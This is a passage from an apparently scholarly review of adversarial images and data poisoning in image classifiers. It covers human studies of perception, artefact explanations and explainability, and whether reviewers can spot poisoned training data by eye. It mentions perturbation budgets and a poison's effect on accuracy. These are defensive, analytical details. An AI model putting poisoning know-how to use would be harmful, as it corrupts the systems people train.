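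That 88% is the share of people who passed the test, and is a poor guide to how often they agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of participants would have passed blindfolded. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. They then repeated the task with ten of the patterns and four labels for each, so that guessing would produce 25% agreement. Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives also fitted the pattern's colours and shapes. With new images that resembled television static, which networks classified confidently, people did no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people were mostly making educated guesses from superficial cues.

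None of Zhou and Firestone's experiments used a small change spread across a whole photograph. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, but think this may be because the eye has limited resolution and contrast sensitivity, not because people recognise objects differently from networks. Dujmović and colleagues reject limited eyesight as the main explanation, because networks also fail when an attack visibly changes an object's colour or pose. This is a good argument about visible changes, but it doesn't establish whether people could interpret the panda's perturbation if their eyes were sharp enough to detect it.

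Of the human experiments, those by Veerabadran and colleagues come closest to the relabelling and poisoning experiments in the size of the change. They included 8/255, the usual poisoning budget, and 2/255, about the average change per colour value that an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10. But their photographs were at least 256 pixels wide, compared with 32 for CIFAR-10, and their perturbations came from several networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues observed informally that a perturbed cat looked more like a dog when the attack used more networks. A perturbation from a single crafting model, as in most of the relabelled and poisoned sets, may therefore be harder for people to interpret.

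### Artefacts and explanations

Buckner argues that a pattern that predicts the label but makes no sense to people could be an artefact, rather than a real property of cats or random noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the way an instrument processes what it records. For example, the flare in a photograph taken towards the sun shows where the sun was, but nobody standing there would have seen those streaks. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot reliably marks the jump's position, although the signal itself has no such peak.

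Networks might similarly create a characteristic pattern when they process photographs of cats, and an attack could imitate this pattern without adding any real feature of cats. The relabelling experiments can't rule this out, because an artefact that most networks share would also transfer between them and help a new network classify clean pictures. The small bias in people counts slightly against it, unless human vision produces some of the same artefacts.

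Buckner connects the problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so we can't decide from the observations alone which word to use for predictions. The twin f′ is similar, since it agrees with f on nearly all natural pictures and differs elsewhere. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the properties that were useful to their ancestors. Networks don't share that history, so they may find predictive patterns that people would never consider. Buckner thinks that some sciences, such as the study of protein folding, might benefit from such patterns, but that researchers first need a theory of the artefacts that networks produce.

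Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of a network's decisions can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on features people can't understand. Suppose a network recognises a dog partly by its muzzle and partly by a faint pattern. An explanation that highlights only the muzzle leaves out part of the reason, while one that includes the pattern is more faithful but may mean nothing to the reader. They argue that the remedy therefore has to start with training. Their conclusion depends on the patterns being incomprehensible to people, which their experiments didn't test. The human studies suggest that this is largely, but not completely, true of small perturbations.

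### Inspecting a training set by eye

The slight human sensitivity to perturbations is unlikely to help a reviewer detect an adversarial poison, in which every label looks right. At a rate of 52%, it would take about 2,500 judgements to put the result two standard errors above chance. The participants who achieved that rate had two versions of each picture and knew which class to look for, while a reviewer normally has one version and doesn't know the target class. The usual poisoning budget of 8/255 is larger than the 2/255 used in that experiment, but people rarely misclassified single pictures even at 16/255.

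Some poisons designed to withstand adversarial training use budgets of 25/255 or 32/255. A reviewer might well notice a perturbation that strong, but could still mistake it for ordinary image noise. Training a network on the data and testing it on pictures from a trusted source is a much better check. A hundred such pictures would be enough to expose the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, which left a ResNet-18 with about 7% accuracy on clean images.
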